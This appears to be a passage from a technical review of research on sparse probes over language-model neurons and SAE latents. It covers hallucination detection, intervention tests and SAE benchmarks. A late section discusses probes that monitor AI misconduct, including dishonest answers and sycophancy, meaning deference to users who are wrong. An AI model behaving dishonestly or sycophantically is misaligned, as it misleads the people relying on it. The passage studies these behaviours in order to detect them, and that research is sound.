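The practical advice is sound, but the explanation is less certain because the domains differ in much more than subject. The model answers in free text only on TriviaQA. In the other domains it chooses from a list, and any wrong choice counts as a "hallucination", including a wrong guess about the tone of a financial news sentence. The two best transfers were from law to science (0.698) and from science to law (0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both subjects need structured reasoning. But these are also the two domains with multiple-choice questions, and the shared format may be the simpler reason.

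The format could also explain their strangest results. Some probes scored far below 0.5 in a new domain, and in one model a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi think the same neurons indicate errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. The probe may instead have learned to detect a particular answer. If a model answers "yes" too often in one task, most of its errors are "yes" answers, and a probe can do well by detecting "yes". In a task where the model answers "no" too often, the same probe will be wrong most of the time. The probe trained on code may well have learned such a shortcut, since it hardly worked in its own domain (0.563 for that model).

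Many of the test sets were also small. The one for moral judgements in Llama 3.1 8B had 26 examples, and the 95% confidence interval for the probe trained on that domain runs from 0.54 to 0.94. Averages over five models and 30 pairs of domains are more reliable than the result for any single pair.

Probes transfer much better between datasets of short factual questions. In the retest on Gemma, all six transfers between TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open had an AUROC above 0.6, and the probe trained on TriviaQA did better on BioASQ (0.868) than on TriviaQA. The weakest transfers came from the BioASQ probe, which fell from 0.969 on BioASQ to 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open. It may have relied on something peculiar to the biomedical questions. Its accuracy on the other two datasets was no better than guessing, so its cut-off did not carry over.

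A failed transfer doesn't prove that the new domain needs different neurons, because these tests reused the probe's weights along with the neurons, and the same neurons might work with new weights. Checking this would require retraining a probe on the old neurons in the new domain and comparing it with a probe on newly selected ones. *NeuroActiSep* retrained a probe on the old neurons but didn't make that comparison. Its neurons consistently beat random ones on only one of its two new datasets.

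## Does the model use the neurons that a probe selects?

A probe can show that a neuron carries information about a property, but not whether the model does anything with it. An MLP neuron affects the rest of the model only through what it adds to the residual stream, which is its activation aⱼ times a fixed output vector vⱼ. Leaving aside later layers and rescaling, it changes the model's score for a candidate next word by

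aⱼ × (vⱼ · u)

where u is the model's output vector for that word. The dot product vⱼ · u is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on French text and 0 on everything else. A probe on this neuron alone is perfect. But if vⱼ is at right angles to the vector of every word, and to every direction that later layers read, the model would produce the same output without the neuron. The probe can't detect this because it reads aⱼ and never vⱼ.

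A probe may select a neuron that the model uses only slightly, which is probably more common than selecting one it doesn't use at all. For example, two neurons may both respond to French, and the probe may select one while later layers depend mostly on the other. A model can also rely on a neuron that doesn't predict the feature by itself, such as one that records only noise for later layers to subtract.

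To find out which neurons a model uses, researchers change some activations while the model runs and observe what happens to the output. They can, for instance, set the activations to zero (ablation), add noise, multiply them by a constant or push them in a chosen direction (steering). Almost any change can disturb a model a little, so the effect should be larger than that of changing equally many random neurons from the same layers by a similar amount. The effect should also be specific to the property. For example, changing the neurons for tense should turn "sleeps" into "slept" rather than into an unrelated token such as a comma.

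One could rank neurons without a probe by intervening on each in turn. Wang and colleagues considered this but found that it would take too much compute, since every neuron would need its own run over the data. The probe therefore selects a shortlist of neurons to test by intervention.

### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov warn against confusing a good ranking with a good probe, and against assuming that a model uses the information its neurons encode. To test whether the model uses this information, they changed the top k hidden-state dimensions of multilingual BERT for every word with a given attribute, then ran the remaining layers. They didn't hide any words from the model, so without the change it would normally reproduce each word.

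They tried setting the dimensions to zero and shifting them towards another value of the attribute, such as from masculine to feminine:

new hⱼ = hⱼ + αⱼ × (mean of hⱼ for feminine words − mean of hⱼ for masculine words)

The factor αⱼ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest. The researchers chose 8 as the maximum using separate data, because smaller shifts changed too few words and larger ones caused too many unrelated errors.

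They measured the share of all predictions that had the correct lemma (the dictionary form of the word) but the wrong value of the attribute. In a test of tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "make", which is still in the present tense, or "prepared", which is a different verb, doesn't. This measure captures only errors specific to the attribute, while the overall error rate also includes other errors.

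Ablation had little of the intended effect. In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not affect the output. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" or, after 600 to 700 dimensions were removed, meaningless punctuation. Sometimes removing the supposedly least important dimensions first had more of the intended effect than removing the most important first.

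Shifting dimensions worked much better than setting them to zero. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 dimensions with the largest mean differences gave 37% of words the wrong gender and raised the error rate to 49%. Setting the same 50 to zero gave an error rate of 1% and changed no genders. Shifting random dimensions raised the error rate only a little, and shifting the lowest-ranked ones had no effect.

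The next table compares the three rankings in the last layer. Each cell gives the share of words that kept their lemma but changed value, at the point where further dimensions stopped helping, and the number of dimensions used:

| Attribute | Weights of a linear probe | Gaussian probe | Mean differences (no probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 | 41%, 120 | 46%, 30 |
| English number | 11%, 130 | 4%, 60 | 17%, 110 |
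| Spanish number | 23%, 150 | 16%, 140 | 40%, 80 |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 | 16%, 110 | 35%, 60 |
| French number | 7%, 110 | 11%, 150 | 33%, 120 |

Across the 24 combinations of eight attributes and three layers, the ranking by mean differences, which uses no probe, had the highest share in 19 and the linear probe's ranking in the other five. But mean differences usually came third when Antverg and Belinkov judged the rankings by a probe's accuracy. They conclude that ranking by mean differences selects more of the neurons that the model uses, but that many of these neurons also serve other attributes, because this ranking also caused more unrelated errors.

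However, the comparison is flawed because the size of each shift is proportional to the difference between the two means, and the ranking without a probe picks the dimensions where this difference is largest. For the same number of dimensions, it therefore moves the hidden state further than the other rankings do, so some of its advantage may come from larger shifts rather than a better choice of neurons. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, ranking by mean differences and ranking by the linear probe performed about equally well.

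The size of the shift also helps explain why ablation failed. Suppose a dimension averages 0.2 for masculine words and 0.5 for feminine ones. Setting it to zero changes the value for a typical masculine word by 0.2. Shifting it by 8 times the difference between the averages raises that value by 2.4, to 2.6, which is far above the value for any normal feminine word. The experiment shows that later layers respond to large changes in these dimensions, but not how much those layers depend on the dimensions in ordinary use.

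### Damage to the whole task

Dalvi and colleagues asked whether the neurons that helped their grammar probes also matter for translation. For comparison, they also ranked neurons without using labels. They trained three translation models on different thirds of the data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other two models, assuming that separately trained networks all learn what the task requires.

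Zeroing the top 50 neurons in this cross-model ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered the score by only half a point. Zeroing neurons in the order given by the part-of-speech or semantic probe did less damage than starting at the top of the cross-model ranking but more than starting at the bottom. The semantic order did slightly more damage than the part-of-speech order.

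So the model uses at least some of the neurons that the probes selected, but its translations depend more on other neurons. This is unsurprising, because translating a sentence takes much more than identifying its parts of speech. The two methods did agree on neurons that track a word's position in the sentence.

BLEU falls whatever goes wrong in a translation, so the drop doesn't show that the model was using the neurons for grammar. The control is also weak, because the neurons at the bottom of the cross-model ranking have no close counterpart in the other models and may do very little. Dalvi and colleagues mention a more direct test, in which they changed neurons for verb tense and could control whether the translation was in the present or past tense. They call these experiments preliminary and give no success rate.

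Wang and colleagues used a better measure of specificity for their skill neurons, whose activations predict the answers to a task. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to an increasing number of MLP neurons and tracked the prompt-tuned model's accuracy. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster when they started with the most predictive neurons than when they added noise to neurons in random order.

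The researchers then disturbed neurons in the order ranked for one task while testing the model on another. They measured how much the first task's neurons mattered to the second by taking the area between two accuracy curves, one for that order and one for a random order. Neurons mattered more when the two tasks were of the same type. On tweets, for example, accuracy fell much faster when they disturbed the neurons for film reviews than when they disturbed random neurons.

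This comparison between tasks is more convincing than the one with random neurons. Most highly predictive neurons are in the upper layers, and Wang and colleagues don't describe matching the random neurons by layer, so noise in the predictive neurons might do more harm just because of their layer. But the neurons for topics or logical inference are presumably in the upper layers too, and they mattered less for sentiment than the sentiment neurons did.

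The result also depends on how one defines a predictive neuron. When Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by an older selectivity index, disturbing the top-ranked neurons did no more harm than disturbing random ones. Earlier researchers who used that index had concluded that selective neurons are no more important than others. Apparently, a ranking can identify neurons that respond to a category without identifying those that affect the answer.

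### One neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. The loss on French text rose by 8% on average in the smallest of the seven Pythia models they studied (70 million parameters) and by 0.2% in the largest (6.9 billion). The loss on text in other languages was nearly unchanged.

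An 8% rise is large for one neuron out of 12,288, and random neurons would be very unlikely to match it. The lack of damage in other languages confirms that the neuron is active only on French text, but it adds little evidence about how the model uses the neuron. Such a neuron is already close to zero on other text, so setting it to zero there changes almost nothing.

The larger model's French neuron may be just as good a detector, even though the effect is much smaller. One neuron is a 43 times smaller share of the larger model, and the effect is 40 times smaller. This suggests that a large model has many other neurons that help it predict French, so no single one matters much. With only two models to compare, though, the match could be a coincidence.

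### Do hallucination neurons cause hallucinations?

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their hallucination neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured what they call over-compliance, rather than the narrower behavior of giving false answers. Over-compliance covers accepting a false premise, following misleading information in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and complying with harmful requests.

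Compliance generally rose as Gao and colleagues increased the factor and fell when they suppressed the neurons. For each unit added to the factor, compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The trend was not always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, the tendency to give in to objections rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that strong amplification can push a model's activations outside their normal range.

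Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance over truth. The evidence for this is incomplete because they don't report the effect of scaling the same number of random neurons, and amplifying any neurons threefold might make a model less careful. The experiment also doesn't test whether the neurons cause the false trivia answers that they predict. Gao and colleagues themselves say that simple scaling is not enough for effective control.

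*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* included the missing control, with random neurons from the same layers in the same numbers. It tested 500 questions per condition with five random seeds and measured accuracy, in percent:

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA (9 neurons) | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ (7 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2 | 47.7 |
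| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA (p < 0.001) and 0.9 points on BioASQ (p = 0.026). The study concludes that these neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce.

The table only weakly supports the claim that the model uses the selected neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and suppressing the selected ones lowered it by only 1.0 point more. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than the drop from suppressing the selected ones. Suppressing seven random neurons out of 348,160 is unlikely to have made the model better at medicine, so the score can probably move by about that much by chance. The significance tests compare the model with the selected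 neurons suppressed to the unchanged model, not to the random control.

It is also surprising that accuracy fell. If these neurons pushed the model towards false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged. One explanation, which fits Gao and colleagues' account, is that the neurons make a model more likely to answer. Suppressing them would then lead it to decline more questions, including some it would have got right, and this study counts refusals as wrong. Another explanation is that suppression damaged the model in general. The study acknowledges that it didn't rule this out, because it tested no other abilities.

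Vankadaru and colleagues, whose probes predicted false medical answers fairly well, ran the most thorough test of whether the signals they detected could also control the model. They steered each model at the layer where detection worked best, using three targets: the neurons with the highest contribution scores, the layer's first principal component, and the difference between the average activations for false and correct answers. They derived the directions from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero.

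Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference of 0.004 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which just includes zero. The chance of a correct answer stayed flat as they increased the steering strength. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

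Some of these tests had little chance of succeeding because they included few false answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave only 89 false answers to one set of 4,992 questions, so the fifth used for testing would contain about 18. The null result is more reliable for the exam questions, where false answers are common. Together, the results are consistent with the selected neurons having a small advantage, but not one large enough to be useful for correcting answers.

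### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Loss responds to very small changes in the model's probabilities, whereas accuracy changes only when the model gives a different answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. If an intervention lowers the right answer's probability to 58%, the loss rises by about 7%, but the model still prefers the right answer. A test of accuracy would probably not detect the 0.2% rise in loss that Gurnee and colleagues found in their largest model.

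An intervention also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. If a model answers a medical question wrongly because it never learned the fact, its neurons may well indicate uncertainty, but turning them up or down won't produce the fact. Compliance is different because the model can either accept a false premise or object to it. This may be why Gao and colleagues could shift compliance while Vankadaru and colleagues couldn't improve correctness. Neither result shows that a few neurons control whether a model hallucinates.

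The number and kind of neurons also matter. Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 of the 768 dimensions in a layer of the hidden state, which is 6.5% of a vector that everything must pass through to reach the output. The nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B are 0.003% of its MLP neurons, and each adds only a small part to the residual stream. The two changes are therefore unlikely to have similar effects.

The two studies that compared hallucination neurons with random ones under intervention found small effects or none. Better controls may also shrink the results for compliance. They are less likely to shrink those for skill neurons, because Wang and colleagues found large differences between the neurons of different tasks.

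Redundancy can explain why a few neurons predict a feature well even though changing them has little effect on the model's output. In the earlier toy model, ten of the less noisy neurons predict nearly as well as any number of them. Suppose the model being probed adds up the signal from 300 such neurons. An intervention would usually have to change most of that total to change the output, and setting ten neurons to zero removes only about 3% of it.

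For the same reason, the model may still use the property even if intervening on a few neurons has only a weak effect. Gurnee and colleagues note that the search for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that duplicate those already chosen. They suggest removing the chosen neurons and searching again until the list is complete. Intervening on all the listed neurons would be a fairer test of whether the model uses the property.

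But redundancy within a layer can't fully explain the medical results. Vankadaru and colleagues also steered along two directions that involve many neurons in the layer, and this gave no reliable control either. Other layers may carry the same signal, and the researchers caution that steering several layers together might still work. The signal may also be a by-product of the model not knowing the answer, rather than a cause of its false answer.

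### If one only wants a detector

These results matter little for detecting false answers rather than preventing them. A detector only has to predict the output, and a neuron that the model doesn't use can do this as well as one that it does. Antverg and Belinkov's comparison suggests that the best ranking of neurons for interventions may even be the wrong one for detection.

The link between a detector's neurons and the property may hold only for some kinds of text. Vankadaru and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. For Llama 3.1 8B, a detector trained on one set of medical exam questions had an AUROC of 0.859 on that set, 0.762 on another set of exam questions and 0.630 on expert-labelled questions about research abstracts. A detector trained on the research questions had an AUROC of 0.834 on those questions and 0.555 on the first set of exam questions.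 Neurons that the model uses to produce its answers might transfer better, but none of these studies tested this.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B answered 21% of the medical questions falsely. When the detector was set to catch 80% of these false answers, 53% of its alarms were false. This is much better than flagging answers at random, which would make 79% of the alarms false, but users might soon ignore the detector.

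Further training of the model is another reason to test a detector again. If the model doesn't use a neuron, training won't necessarily preserve the link between the neuron's activation and the property. Gao and colleagues' probes did work on both the original and the instruction-tuned versions of their models, so the link can survive a good deal of training.

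## Sparse probes on learned features instead of neurons

A sparse probe on neurons works well only if a few neurons encode the property. But many features may be in superposition, meaning that overlapping combinations of neurons represent them. A probe for such a feature might need dozens of neurons, each of which also responds to other things. If a method could first separate the features and give each its own activation value, the probe might need only one of those values.

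The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vectors without using any labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

Here x is the activation vector, h is a longer list of numbers called latents, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the L1 penalty keeps most latents at zero on any one input. For Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden state has 2,304 dimensions, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

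The simplified "social security" example shows how probing latents could help. That phrase gives three neurons a total activation of 3, while every other phrase gives them 2 or less. A latent that computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2.5) is 0.5 on "social security" and 0 on everything else. A probe can therefore detect the phrase from this one latent instead of needing all three neurons.

However, each latent in the basic SAE has a weight for every coordinate of the activation vector, just as a full probe does. A probe on one latent is therefore sparse only in the number of weights it fits to the labels. It saves no memory if one has to store the whole activation vector to compute the latent.

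Latents seem easier to interpret than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compares the latents of SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream with the model's MLP neurons. In a random sample of 50 of each, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret. An automated test also rated the latents as more specific.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was Gemma 2 9B. To build an SAE probe, they computed the latents from the hidden state at the last token, kept the k latents whose means differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression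 with an L1 penalty. They mostly used k = 16 and k = 128.

An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so its latents lose some information. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected little benefit when clean data was plentiful. They thought latents might help when a full probe is hard to train, and tested four such conditions:

| Condition | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples |
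| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Shifted data | Test examples altered, for instance by translation (8 datasets) |

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the sparse probes with strong baselines, including a full probe with an L2 penalty, a logistic regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour method, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. All of these baselines used the original hidden state, and the researchers tried ten settings for each.

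For the first two conditions, they tested whether a researcher would benefit from adding SAE probes to their options. They picked the baseline with the best AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and did the same. This avoids the mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, it picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average didn't improve meaningfully at any setting. For noisy labels and shifted data, where validation scores would be misleading, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with the full probe, which did better on average in both conditions.

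A latent can be too specific to work on shifted data. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. It responded to the English words and didn't activate at all on the French phrase.

### Why the verdict became more negative

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried this too, and the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

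The baseline, however, still read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave it access to all the tokens through an attention probe, which computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the hidden state at token t, the learned vector q sets each token's weight, and v reads out the property. With this baseline included, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The paper mentions 60 datasets for this experiment, but the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Either way, the winning method changed on only a few datasets.

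Something similar happened when they used latents to find flaws in datasets. In a collection of human- and AI-written texts, the latent that best identified AI writing responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts turned out to end in a full stop more often. But the full probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on other text, so it could have revealed the same flaw.

In a post about the paper, Subhash and Josh, its two lead authors, call their results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier report. They found that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked harder for a good baseline. They still consider latents somewhat useful for investigating data. Latents with ready-made descriptions made the flaws much easier to find, and a full probe might not reveal a flaw that was only its second or third most important signal.

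One result does favour small probes on latents. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many labels were doubtful, and 25% of the labels differed from the majority vote of three language models. All the probes were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall, but on the sentences whose labels had changed, a probe on a single latent did better than one on 128 latents, which did considerably better than the full probe. A probe with fewer weights presumably has less capacity to fit mistakes in its labels.

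The broader failure could mean that SAEs find the wrong features, or that even the right features wouldn't help a probe much. Synthetic data can help separate these explanations because researchers know which features they put in. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.974 for full probes trained to detect such features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A perfect set of latents would include one for each feature, so the SAE is at least part of the problem. Sparse probes might still become competitive if a better method of finding features is developed.

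### Sparse probing as a test of SAEs

Researchers also use sparse probes to evaluate SAEs. In the top-1 test, they choose the best latent for a concept and measure how accurately a probe on it classifies examples. The top-5 test allows five latents. These tests are meant to measure how well the SAE isolates a concept that people recognise, so a high score doesn't mean the chosen latents match a full probe.

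Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on 35 tasks, including languages, professions and news topics. Every SAE they tested on Gemma 2 2B did significantly better than a probe on the same number of hidden-state dimensions, which scored 0.65. This is good evidence that latents are a better unit than hidden-state dimensions, but weaker evidence that they are better than MLP neurons, which are more plausibly a natural unit because of the nonlinear function.

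Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how much the scores vary by chance. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to indicate a real difference:

| Test | Average accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, top-1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Original tasks, top-5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
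| Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, top-1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, top-5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable SAE test Chanin examined, but even it had difficulty distinguishing variants of the same design. Results also depend on the choice of tasks. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat its competitors on the original tasks but did only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

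Detecting a concept often takes more than one latent. For one SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average AUROC over the 113 tasks was 0.791 with one latent and 0.859 with five. The model itself may spread those concepts over several features, or the SAE may only have failed to learn a suitable latent.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, show that an SAE's design can greatly affect sparse probing accuracy. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's activation depends on the length of the activation vector as well as its direction, so some latents mostly detect long vectors. They made the activation depend mainly on direction. On Qwen3 8B, average top-1 accuracy over eight datasets rose from 0.667 to 0.813, while the SAE reconstructed the hidden state about as well as before. Top-5 accuracy rose less, by 9.4 points, perhaps because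 several mediocre latents can partly make up for a missing good one. Since the language model was the same throughout, a low top-1 score evidently doesn't prove that a concept is spread out in the model.

A high score doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. One likely reason is that there are so many latents to choose from (73,728 in Gemma 2 2B) that some may predict a concept well even if training did little to shape them.

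As with hallucination neurons, the set of latents selected can depend on chance. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, note that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn substantially different latents, and they propose a training method that makes the latents more consistent. Finding a good latent for sycophancy in one ordinary SAE doesn't guarantee that a second SAE would contain the same one.

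### Rare examples and sycophancy

Probes that need little data are well suited to detecting misconduct by AI systems, because developers may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour but only a handful of misconduct. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tests several types of probe in this situation, including SAE probes with k = 1,024. The tasks are detecting spam with Gemma 2 9B and detecting dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B.

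With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negatives worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The average AUROC of the five best probes rose by 0.045 for spam, with 1,750 negatives, and by 0.055 for dishonesty, with 340. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. This is useful for training a monitor, but it isn't evidence that latents help, because the gain came from the extra negatives and the averages combine different types of probe. The SAE probes were also not very sparse, since the 1,024 latents they used are a sixteenth of those in the SAE for spam.

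In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to study sycophancy, the tendency to defer to users even when they are wrong. They trained probes on two Gemma 2 models to recognise sycophantic responses. A probe on the original activations was 100% accurate, while one on SAE latents from several layers was 93 to 100% accurate. They still preferred the SAE probe because it was easier to interpret. A few of its weights stood out from the rest, whereas the other probe's weights all clustered around zero.

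The paper contradicts itself on whether the SAE probe trades accuracy for readability. Some of its results suggest that it does, but the paper also reports accuracies of about 60% for the probe on the original activations and 80% for the SAE probe, without explaining the discrepancy. The study therefore can't settle which probe is more accurate, though its claim about readability doesn't depend on these figures.

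O'Brien and colleagues then used each probe to choose a small part of the model to retrain. They call the selected units MLP neurons, although their description suggests coordinates of the MLP blocks' input. In the 9B model, the two choices gave the following shares of sycophantic answers, in percent:

| Questions about | Before retraining | Chosen with the SAE probe | Chosen with the other probe |
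|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 98.7 | 60.8 | 69.6 |
| Language technology | 98.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
| Politics | 74.2 | 86.1 | 92.2 |

The SAE probe led to the better result on two of the three sets, but retraining with either probe made the model more sycophantic about politics. Being able to read a probe's weights wasn't a reliable guide to what to change.

### Neurons and latents at equal k

One way to test whether neurons are the wrong unit is to compare equal numbers of MLP neurons and learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder has many sparse latents, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing one vector. They compared neurons with eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on the 113 datasets. The neurons did as well as the transcoder or better in every case.

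To compare neurons and learned features fairly, they set all but the most active neurons to zero on each token and counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. The neurons in this comparison are therefore slightly processed, but the processing doesn't require training a dictionary.

Part of the explanation may be that transcoders often learn latents that duplicate single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, such latents accounted for 58% of all latent activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were more likely than other latents to reappear when training started from a different random seed. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. In one with a million latents,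 about half of the latents that reappeared matched a neuron.

Learned features, or latents, matched the 1,500 two-word phrases clearly better than individual neurons did. The text that activated a latent most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while hardly any neuron responded most strongly to its phrase. Small sets of neurons still detected the phrases almost perfectly on this data, but they were a poor explanation of what the model represents. Early layers also had few latents that matched neurons, which fits the evidence that superposition is most common there.

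The comparison doesn't cover SAEs trained on the residual stream, which can also pick up information from attention blocks and earlier layers. But it is evidence against the general claim that a sparse probe needs learned features to work well.

### Circuits made of neurons

Superposition would also make it hard to explain a model's behaviour with a small set of neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. They kept a set of components, replaced everything else with its average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of it, so neurons explained the behaviour as compactly as SAE latents did.

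The result depended on the method used to rank the components. With integrated gradients, a common method that estimates each component's effect by gradually changing its activation, neurons did somewhat worse than latents. The gap closed with RelP, a newer method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when tracing effects backwards. Some earlier evidence against neurons may therefore have reflected a poor ranking. However, this comparison used a simple task, subject-verb agreement, and sentences that followed four fixed templates.

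Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched much more widely. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages and recorded which neurons most influenced each next-word prediction. They then looked for groups of neurons that often appeared together, and tested the groups on new passages. One test removed the group, and another removed nearly all the other neurons in its layers.

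One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping them and four others, which ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of passages, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave only 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so the other five seem to compensate for the missing one.

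They found thousands of such groups, including some for closing brackets, copying names and adding numbers. But the groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of the new passages, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining computations may not be sparse in neurons, and that others may involve groups their search missed.
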